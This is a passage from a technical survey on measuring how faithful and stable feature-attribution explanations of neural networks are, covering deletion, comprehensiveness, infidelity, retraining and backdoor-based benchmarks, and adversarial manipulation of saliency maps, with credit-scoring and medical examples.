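Caraker and colleagues' 2026 survey extends the retraining question to tabular medical data and reports unstable feature rankings in six of nine healthcare datasets, although two of the nine cover software defects and the biodegradability of chemicals. In the more relevant breast cancer results, two measurements of nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 boosted-tree models. A researcher who trained one model to find the stronger predictor of the two could have reached the opposite conclusion with a different random seed.

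## Measuring faithfulness to the model

A randomisation test shows only that an attribution depends on the network's weights. People who rely on the scores also need to know how accurately they describe what the network does with a particular input. Nobody has a correct attribution to compare them with, so most faithfulness tests change the input, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the scores imply. The tester has to choose which features to change, what to replace them with and which response counts as success. These choices can reverse the ranking of two attributions.

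### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes features in the order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Write $x^{\setminus k}$ for the input without its $k$ highest-scoring features and $d$ for the number of features. The deletion score is the average height of the curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{\setminus k}\big)$$

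Lower is better. The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a higher average is better.

A network needs a number for every feature, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value. For example, the model $f = 2a + 3b$ outputs 9 at $a = 3$, $b = 1$. The table compares two sets of replacement values.

| Replacement for (a, b) | Outputs if a goes first | Outputs if b goes first | Deletion score, a first | Deletion score, b first |
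|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3, then 0 | 6, then 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 9, then 6 | 6, then 6 | 7.5 | 6 |

If the test replaces deleted features with zeros, it favors attributions that rank a first, as Gradient × Input does with scores of 6 and 3. If it uses the values (3, 0) instead, it favors those that rank b first, as the plain gradient does with scores of 2 and 3. Integrated Gradients does best in either test when its baseline matches the test's. A supplier that computes attributions against a black image and then deletes pixels by painting them black has therefore given its own method an advantage.

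Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, generalise this to all linear models. If the tester replaces features with 0, the best order ranks features by weight multiplied by value. Gradient × Input produces this order, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. This second result is backwards for the metric as they define it. Positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so disturbing the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. In the example, the expected outputs are 10 and 11.5 if a is disturbed first, but 10.5 and 11.5 if b is. Their main point still holds after this correction, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, not on the feature values.

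### How the replacement changes the ranking of methods

Picard and colleagues also tested ResNet50, an image classifier, on 14,000 explanations. They replaced pixels in 11 ways, including with single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion test ranked the attribution methods very differently depending on the replacement, while the insertion test gave a much more stable ranking.

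To find out why, they measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, so a method scores well if the first few pixels it restores produce an image closer to the training data. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles images unlike its training data more than how it handled the original image.

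With a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, deletion was again unreliable and insertion was less stable than before, based on 6,000 explanations and nine replacements. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce the dependence on the replacement. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and ten replacements and found that the rankings still changed.

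A good replacement should remove the information in a region without creating an image unlike the training data. None of the usual replacements did both. When the researchers showed ResNet50 an image consisting only of replacement values, it often predicted a class with high confidence, so a patch that looks empty to a person can still affect the network's prediction. The same problem occurs in tabular data. If a bank replaces a 60-year-old applicant's age with 25 but leaves her 35 years of credit history, the model scores an applicant who could not exist.

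Filling the gap with realistic content can make the test misleading. Picard and colleagues use a well-known example in which a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The attribution correctly highlights the snow, but when the snow is removed, an image generator fills the gap with more snow. The network's output hardly changes, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. A generator could likewise redraw a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

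Their remedy is to compute a separate replacement image for each network. They look for an image that produces no activity in the network's last layer before the logits:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|^2$$

Here $h$ gives the activations that enter the final layer, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns spatial frequencies into an image, $r$ is the average strength of each frequency in the dataset, and $\varphi$ contains the phases that the optimiser can change. If the minimum is 0, the final layer's constant terms alone determine the logits. Fixing $r$ keeps the image statistically closer to a photograph.

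This image offered a better compromise than the standard replacements, but the optimiser may not find the best solution. The image also differs between networks, so their deletion scores are harder to compare. A better compromise does not prove that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct, because the study had no known attributions to check it against.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

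For text, Sarpong and Commey credit DeYoung and colleagues with the names of two related measures. Both evaluate a rationale $R$, a set of words that the explanation selects, such as the five with the highest scores. With $P$ for the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = P(x) - P\big(x^{\setminus R}\big), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = P(x) - P\big(x^{R}\big)$$

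The first compares the model's output on the full text with its output on the text without $R$, and a large difference is good. The second compares the model's output on the full text with its output on $R$ alone, and a small difference is good.

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative because it contains both "terrible" and "awful". Deleting "terrible" might lower the probability only to 0.93, since "awful" remains, and keeping only "terrible" might lower it to 0.94. As a rationale, "terrible" then has a poor comprehensiveness of 0.02 and an excellent sufficiency of 0.01. Both scores are correct, because "terrible" was enough to support the prediction but wasn't necessary for it.

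Deleting words leaves fragments that the model may never have seen in training, so a change in the output can also come from broken grammar. Comparing two methods requires rationales of equal length, because the explanation's comprehensiveness would probably be much higher if it could select both words.

### Language models and the amount of text kept

Later metrics for language models avoid cutting off the ranking at a fixed number of words. Soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, after scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1. Soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) removes it with that probability. Both measure how far the probabilities of the next token move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1:

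$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

$\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ are the distances after each operation, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance after setting every embedding to zero.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these metrics reflect the size of an attribution's scores as well as its quality. Decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, generate text one token at a time, and attribution scores can vary widely in size between methods and between generation steps. In an extreme case, a useless method that gives every token a score close to 1 keeps nearly all the text in one test and removes nearly all of it in the other, so the formulas give it about 1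 on both metrics, the maximum for Soft-NS.

They correct this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of the $m$ scores equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, suppose method A scores five tokens 0.81 and another five 0.09, while method B scores the same tokens 0.9 and 0.3. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but A keeps 4.5 tokens on average and B keeps 6. With $\pi = 0.6$, the tester raises A's scores to the power ½, which makes them equal to B's, so the two methods get the same result. The tester repeats the comparison for many values of $\pi$ and reports the whole curve. If sufficiency is high at a small $\pi$, a few tokens contain most of the information the model needs.

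The correction cannot always reach its target, because a score of exactly 0 stays at 0 under any positive power. For example, a method that gives 40% of the tokens a score of 0 cannot reach a target of 0.8 unless the tester first adds a small constant to the scores. The test also still sets embeddings to zero, so the inputs remain artificial.

Huang and Chan propose two versions of the test that differ in how they treat attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the dynamic version, the model recomputes attention for the altered text and may compensate by using other tokens. The fixed version keeps the attention from the original text, so it is closer to how the model produced the original output.

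The Grad-ELLM study mainly tested two open models released in 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Grad-ELLM, the gradient-based method it introduced, did well on the corrected comprehensiveness metric, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The comprehensiveness result would be more convincing if it came from researchers who had not designed both the method and the metric.

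### Infidelity

Deletion curves depend only on the order of the features, so they cannot test a statement about the size of a score. Infidelity, the squared error in the output changes that an attribution predicts, can. With $I$ for the amounts that the tester subtracts from the features, the formula is

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i A_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

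Lower values are better. Each score $A_i$ must measure the effect per unit of the feature. Gradients already do, but an Integrated Gradients score measures the feature's total contribution, so the tester must first divide it by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

The size of the changes can determine which method scores better. The imaginary lender's refused applicant has four missed payments, for which the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives −3, or −0.75 per payment.

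| Change in missed payments | $f(x) - f(x - I)$ | Prediction from the gradient | Prediction from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| From 4 to 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

For the small change, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients has 0.56. For the large change, the gradient has 9 and Integrated Gradients has 0. The large change is the relevant test because the refusal letter compares the applicant with people who have no missed payments. A lender that tuned its method on small random noise would prefer the gradient and leave the main reason out of the letter.

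Infidelity is also hard to interpret without knowing the lowest value that any attribution could reach. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the best possible scores, which are the least-squares fit to the model's responses:

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}\big[I I^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]$$

For the product $f = ab$ at (1, 1), suppose the tester sets a, b or both to 0 with equal probability. The output falls by 1 every time. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.11, with a score of 2/3 for each feature. It cannot be lower because the features interact. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each feature 1/2 and has an infidelity of 0.17. Reporting the minimum next to the result shows how much of the error comes from the attribution method.

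### Removing features and retraining

If a network has never seen pictures with grey patches, one solution is to train it on them. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed for this reason, the tester removes the top $k\%$ of features from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy on test data. The tester then does the same with randomly chosen features. The result is the difference in accuracy:

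$$\text{ROAR}_k = \text{accuracy}(\text{random } k\% \text{ removed}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\% \text{ removed})$$

A large positive difference suggests that the attribution found useful features. A companion test, Keep And Retrain, keeps only the top $k\%$.

The new network has been trained on altered images, but it isn't the network that the attribution explained. Suppose a credit model relies mostly on gross income, which is almost perfectly correlated with take-home pay, and an attribution correctly ranks gross income first. When the tester removes gross income and retrains, the new network uses take-home pay instead and is nearly as accurate, so ROAR wrongly suggests that gross income did not matter to the original model.

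The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. If an attribution method outlines handwritten digits, the new network can recognize a 7 from the shape of the grey patch that replaced it. Accuracy then stays high even though the method found the right pixels.

ROAR requires a new training run for every method and every value of $k$, and it produces one result for a whole dataset. It can help a researcher find features useful for a task, but it cannot show a refused applicant or her lender that the reasons in her letter are faithful to the model.

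### Planting the right answer

Another approach is to build a network whose behaviour the tester already knows. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, do this with a backdoor, a pattern that makes a network predict a class of the attacker's choice. The test has four steps:

1. Add a pattern, the trigger, to some training images, relabel them as the target class and retrain the network.
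2. Show the network a new image with the trigger and compute the attribution for the target class.
3. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the image without the trigger.
4. Check whether the network still predicts the target class, and how much of the trigger the replaced pixels covered.

The replacement values come from a real version of the same image, so the test avoids grey patches and random noise. If $T$ is the set of trigger pixels and $S$ the set of highest-scoring pixels, the coverage is

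$$\text{Trigger recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}$$

The researchers also measured whether the logit for the original class recovered. Without this check, an attribution method could score well by picking pixels that suppress the target class for unrelated reasons, much as an adversarial attack would.

One study compared nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Methods based on single gradients tended to do best, while those that integrate along a path were more consistent across datasets. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method. All nine were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the true one. The methods did not locate more visible triggers more easily.

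The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did better with absolute values than with signed scores, while integration methods depended less on this choice. If a tester uses signed values for one method and absolute values for another, a difference in their results may therefore come from the signs.

Yang and colleagues rated benchmarks on four criteria: whether the test leaves the model unchanged, leaves the input distribution unchanged, has a known right answer and reacts to small differences between attributions. They gave their own benchmark 3.5 points out of 4, the highest rating in their comparison. The criteria are sensible, but the benchmark was designed around them, so its top rating is not surprising.

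Even this right answer is only partly known, because the network may learn to recognise just one corner of the trigger. A faithful map would then highlight only that corner and have low recall. Other benchmarks with planted answers have similar problems. One treats an object's area in an artificial scene as the correct region, although the network can also use the object's shadow. Others use boxes drawn by people, which show where the object is but not which pixels the network used.

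A hospital can use a planted marker to reject an attribution method that fails to find even a simple shortcut. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because pneumonia is diffuse and varies from patient to patient, and the clinic uses a different network from the one trained with the marker.

### Eight criteria in one formula

Two faithfulness tests will sometimes give their best scores to different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, built a model with four features in which this happens even though every number is exact. The model's score is 20 with all four features present. Removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each rationale consists of the two features with the highest attribution scores.

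| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution does best on each metric. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 alone has a small effect, but removing both eliminates nearly the whole score.

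The three researchers rewrote eight existing criteria in a common form to find out where they differ:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, the rule $\ell$ assigns a mark to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the marks, usually by averaging them. Writing a criterion in this form does not change how it ranks explanations. The eight criteria fall into three groups.

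| What the explanation is taken to claim | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The scores match the sizes of output changes | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation, which correlates the summed scores of random sets of features with the output drop after replacing them |
| Changing the top features changes the output | Comprehensiveness; AOPC, the average drop while replacing the top regions one after another; PGI, the average change in either direction after adding noise to the top features |
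| The top features support the output, or the others hardly matter | Sufficiency; insertion; PGU, the average change after adding noise to the remaining features |

The formula covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so it excludes ROAR. It also makes explicit some choices that are easy to miss, such as how many tokens to include in a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues averaged comprehensiveness over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. A score based on only the top 5% is a different measure, even if it is also called comprehensiveness.

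### Error or a choice of what to measure

Two criteria could give different results because their designers had different ideas of faithfulness, because the criteria test different claims, or because one measures the same quantity less accurately. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason best explains the differences among their eight criteria. One reader may interpret a list of scores as a forecast of output changes, another as a ranking, and a third as a selection of features that are enough for the prediction. "Faithful" means accurate, and nobody can check accuracy before settling which claim the scores represent.

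This is convincing for the four-feature model, where the metrics disagree even though there is no measurement error. It is less convincing for the 11 replacements in the ImageNet study. Whether testers paint pixels grey or fill them with noise, they usually want to measure how much the output depended on the information in those pixels. If the network responds to the grey itself, that is measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement can be part of the claim being tested or part of how it is measured, depending on the setting.

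Their evidence that the criteria share one idea of faithfulness also depends partly on how they selected the criteria. The formula admits only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so it excludes any that require an explanation to match the network's internal computation.

For a similar reason, Sarpong and Commey want comparisons between attribution methods to keep the baseline and the perturbations the same.

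### Choosing a metric for a stated use

The sentence that the attribution has to support usually determines the comparison and often the replacement as well.

| Statement | What to change | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| "The diagnosis depended on the highlighted tissue" | Replace it with healthy tissue, and do the same for equally large random areas | Comprehensiveness relative to the random areas |
| "The highlighted tissue was enough for the diagnosis" | Keep it and replace the other suspicious areas | Sufficiency |
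| "Compared with applicants we only just approved, these factors raised your risk most" | Give the named factors those applicants' values | Fall in the logit difference, compared with other sets of factors |
| "This score is the factor's share of the difference" | Replace random groups of factors with baseline values | Infidelity or faithfulness correlation |
| "The answer relied mainly on these words" | Remove the same expected amount of text for each method | Comprehensiveness corrected for retained text |
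| "This method can find shortcuts" | Plant a marker and replace it with the original pixels | Trigger recall and recovery of the original output |

Picard and colleagues want replacements that don't depend on the image, but the healthy tissue in the first row depends on the patient's own X-ray. Their rule suits a general benchmark, where the tester doesn't know what the network uses. A clinician who asks about diseased as opposed to healthy tissue has already chosen healthy tissue as the alternative. Someone should still check that the filled-in area looks healthy and that no disease has reappeared in it.

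US rules on refusal notices only partly settle these choices. The official commentary requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who group features into factors, compute Shapley values relative to an approved applicant and name the factors with the largest values. The procedure permits several reference applicants, and its published example uses one at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold, as in one of the commentary's example methods, because a notice should explain how the applicant fell short of it.

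The law does not specify how to treat factors that act together. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the combination, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

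A faithfulness test can miss this. Replacing both named factors lowers the log-odds by 5.5, and replacing the two unnamed ones lowers them by only 4, so the notice passes. But replacing late payments and credit use would lower them by 7. A lender with ten factors can test every pair, since there are only 45. It should also change factors one at a time, although neither test is enough alone. If a model imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a single-factor test gives each an effect of 0.

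### Reporting metrics that disagree

The tester should name the main metric before seeing the results and report the others separately. An average of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness has no clear meaning, because the three metrics have different units and test different claims. For each metric, the report should give the altered inputs, the replacement values, the rule for success, how results are combined, and the result of a random ranking. It should also give the share of individual explanations that fail, since the average can be good even when explanations for one group of applicants are much worse.

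Disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency can provide information about the model. If comprehensiveness is poor but sufficiency is good, the model probably has a second source of the same evidence, like "terrible" and "awful" in the film review. If comprehensiveness is good but sufficiency is poor, the selected features probably work only together with others. In the second case, a hospital could say that the output depended on the highlighted area, but not that this area was enough for the diagnosis.

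The ranking of attribution methods can depend on what replaces the highlighted area of an image. Suppose method A scores better than method B when a hospital fills that area with healthy tissue, but worse when it uses random noise. If the hospital's claim is about healthy tissue, the healthy-tissue result is the relevant one, and the hospital can report it as the main result alongside the noise result. If the ranking also changes between two equally realistic ways of generating healthy tissue, the hospital has no good evidence that either method is more faithful.

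## Measuring how stable an attribution is

An attribution can be faithful for one chest X-ray and still look very different from the attribution for a second X-ray taken moments later, even though the network gives both the same diagnosis. A clinician comparing the two maps would not know which part of the lung to examine. Nielsen and colleagues ask for stability, which means that the attribution should change very little while the prediction stays the same. They also ask that the attribution change when a small change to the input alters the prediction, as in an attack designed to fool the network.

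A faithful attribution doesn't always have to change when the decision does. Suppose an applicant's income rises by €20, which lifts her score with the imaginary lender from −0.01 to 0.01, just past the cut-off. The decision changes, but the model weighs her income, debt and missed payments exactly as before, so a faithful attribution of the score stays almost the same. A large change is justified only if the model now relies on different features, or if the attribution explains whichever class the network predicts and so switches to another logit.

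### Why a small change can reverse the scores

Suppose a bank rates each applicant by the higher of her scores from two credit agencies, so the model is $f = \max(a, b)$. The table shows what happens when one applicant's second score rises from 0.99 to 1.01.

| Input (a, b) | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Exact Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
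| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.01) | (0.50, 0.51) |

The output changes by 0.01, but the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Integrated Gradients also flips, because the straight line from (0, 0) to the applicant stays on one side of $a = b$, so the average gradient along it equals the gradient at the applicant. The Shapley values hardly change, although they also add up to the output.

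The gradient flips because of input curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes as the input changes. For a smooth function, the Hessian $H$ measures it. This is the table of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, and for a small input change $\delta$

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The function $\max(a, b)$ is linear on each side of $a = b$, so all its curvature is at the kink where the two sides meet. A ReLU network also consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that attributions are especially fragile for inputs near these kinks.

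Over short distances, curvature affects the gradient far more than the output. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a step of length $r$ can change the gradient by up to $Kr$. For the output, *SAFARI* (2022) gives the bound

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|\, r + \frac{K}{2} r^2$$

With $K = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.01$, the gradient can change by 10 while curvature adds at most 0.05 to the change in the output, so a stable prediction is not evidence that the attribution is stable.

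### Average-case and worst-case sensitivity

Let $x'$ be any input within a distance $r$ of $x$ that gets the same prediction, and let $A(x)$ be the attribution. Three measures are in common use:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \|A(x') - A(x)\|, \qquad S_{\max} = \max_{x'} \|A(x') - A(x)\|, \qquad L = \max_{x' \ne x} \frac{\|A(x') - A(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Average-case sensitivity, $S_{\text{avg}}$, measures how much an attribution changes under ordinary noise, and worst-case sensitivity, $S_{\max}$, does so for the most damaging input change of the permitted size. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced the worst-case measure as max-sensitivity. The local Lipschitz constant, $L$, is the change in the attribution divided by the distance the input moved. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis, 2018) proposed it as a measure of stability.

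For the bank's first applicant, if $a$ stays at 1.00 and $b$ varies evenly by up to 0.02 around 0.99, the gradient flips in the quarter of that range where $b$ exceeds 1. Each flip changes the gradient by a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, so the average-case sensitivity is 0.35 and the worst-case sensitivity is 1.41. The Lipschitz constant is 141, because the kink is 0.01 away. It would be over 14,000 for an applicant at (1.00, 0.9999), and it grows without limit as the applicant approaches the kink. This is why *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* prefers max-sensitivity for gradients of ReLU networks. The choice of $r$ matters just as much, since all three measures are 0 if $b$ varies by only 0.009.

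Testers usually estimate average-case sensitivity by adding random noise to the input, recomputing the attribution and averaging the differences. Many estimate worst-case sensitivity the same way, but keep the largest difference instead of the average. *NoiseGrad* (2021), for example, uses ten noisy copies and changes each input value by up to 0.2. Estimating the Lipschitz constant requires a search for the largest ratio of attribution change to input change. Many explanation methods cannot be differentiated from end to end, so the search cannot just follow a gradient. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) suggests Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try.

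The largest difference in a random sample cannot exceed the true maximum and is often far below it. If the attribution flips in only 1% of the neighbourhood, ten random samples miss the flip about 90% of the time. The problem is much worse for images. Suppose a network curves in just one direction of its input space. A step of length $r$ in that direction changes the gradient by $Kr$, but a random step of the same length typically changes it by only $Kr/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the largest change among ten random steps would typically be about 0.5% of the worst case. Real networks curve in many directions, which narrows the gap, but testers still need to search for the worst case rather than rely on random samples.

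Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by 100 divides its sensitivity by 100 without changing the ranking of the features, so testers need to scale attributions to a common size before comparing methods. Even then, no value of the Lipschitz constant is right for every use, and Alvarez-Melis only compares methods with each other.

The lender's specification avoids this difficulty by counting how often a 1% change in the money amounts alters the factors named in the letter. A worst-case version of this test is more practical with ten factors than with thousands of pixels. If five of the factors are money amounts, there are only 32 combinations of moving each one up or down by 1%, and the lender can try them all for every refusal, along with some random values in between.

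### The founding studies

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They computed attribution maps for each prediction with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, then changed the pixel values by up to 8, about 3% of the usual range of 0 to 255. One method moved every pixel randomly up or down. The others took up to 300 steps to search for a change that would, for instance, lower the scores of the most important pixels or shift the map's centre of mass. The predicted label had to stay the same. The researchers compared the maps from before and after the change by rank correlation and by the overlap between their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

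Random noise alone reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. Two unrelated maps would share about 2% of these pixels by chance. The noise changed the overall shape of the maps only a little, however, so a person looking at a heatmap might not notice much. The directed searches changed the maps far more, and in one example they moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but the attacks still worked.

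Ghorbani and colleagues blame the large number of input values as well as the curvature. They consider a model $S = g(w \cdot x)$, in which a curved function $g$ acts on a weighted sum. When the input changes by $\delta$, the relative change in each feature's gradient is approximately

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

If an attacker moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the terms of $w \cdot \delta$ add up instead of partly cancelling, and their total grows with the number of features. Consistent with this, attributions for the small images of CIFAR-10 were more stable than those for ImageNet. But the formula changes every feature's attribution by the same proportion, so in this model neither the ranking nor a map scaled to a fixed total would change. The ranking can change only if the network combines several such units with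 different weights.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the false map would look like. They picked two photographs, computed the attribution map $h^t$ of one, and adjusted the pixels of the other to minimise

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the attribution, $g$ the network's output, $x$ the original photograph, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalizes changes in the output. The experiment covered 100 images with each of six methods, including Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, on the network VGG-16. In one case, an altered photograph of a dog produced the attribution map of a cat. The altered maps closely resembled their targets for every method, no classification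 changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other convolutional networks gave comparable results.

Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. On a circle of radius 0.01, for example, a move of 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees. For networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and with gradients scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

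$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

where $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs with the same output, $d_g$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's strongest curvature. $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ sets how closely softplus imitates the kink of a ReLU. As the imitation improves, the right-hand limit grows without bound. The theorem shows that low curvature is enough to keep a gradient stable. It does not show that high curvature always makes it unstable, and it covers only the gradient, whereas the attack also worked on methods that pass relevance back through the layers.

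Both attacks require access to the network and control over the input. They matter most when whoever supplies the input benefits from a misleading map. A hospital that faces no such attacker should worry more about the random noise.

### Measurements on newer networks

The networks in these experiments are now old. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention. They trained both from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and searched for the worst small change to each image. Their measure scales every attribution to length 1 and subtracts a penalty if the output changes:

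$$\mathcal{R} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| \frac{A(x)}{\|A(x)\|} - \frac{A(x + \delta)}{\|A(x + \delta)\|} \right\| - \gamma\, \|l - l'\|$$

Here $l$ and $l'$ are the log-probabilities before and after the change. A value of 0 means the direction of the attribution did not change, and the maximum is about 2. For the gradient, ResNet-50 averaged 0.61 and the transformer 0.11. If the penalty is negligible, the attribution turned by about 35 and 6 degrees, respectively. The spread for ResNet-50 was ±0.5, so individual images can differ greatly from the average.

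This is not enough to call transformers stable. The transformer classified only 67% of the validation images correctly, compared with 77% for ResNet-50, and the researchers had given it ReLUs, whereas vision transformers normally use a smoother activation function. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reported a less favourable result from a different test, which compared attributions before and after flipping an image horizontally. On its stability measure, where higher is better, ViT-B/16 scored 0.14 and the larger ViT-L/16 scored 0.15 before any special training. A flip leaves the content of most photographs intact but changes nearly every pixel, so low curvature around the original image does not keep the attribution stable.

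Stability depends as much on the attribution method as on the network. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had limited stability on transformers whose attention covers the whole image. Attention rollout was consistently stable but located objects poorly, and it could be computed for only one of the eight networks. A hospital that replaces a convolutional network with a transformer therefore has to repeat its stability tests, even if it keeps the same attribution method.

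### Stable attributions can be useless

A method that gives every feature the same score for every input is perfectly stable but explains nothing. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* notes that such a map gets the best possible max-sensitivity. Mehrpanah and colleagues saw something close to this when they replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function. Its sensitivity fell to 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. They also prove that maps made from attention weights can change less if the layer has to spread its attention more evenly. When attention is completely uniform, the map gives every part of the input the same score.

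A more serious objection is that a faithful attribution has to be unstable if the model's behavior changes abruptly between similar inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this and argue that the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered image, but the network itself is fragile. Smoothing the attribution map would then hide a real property of the model.

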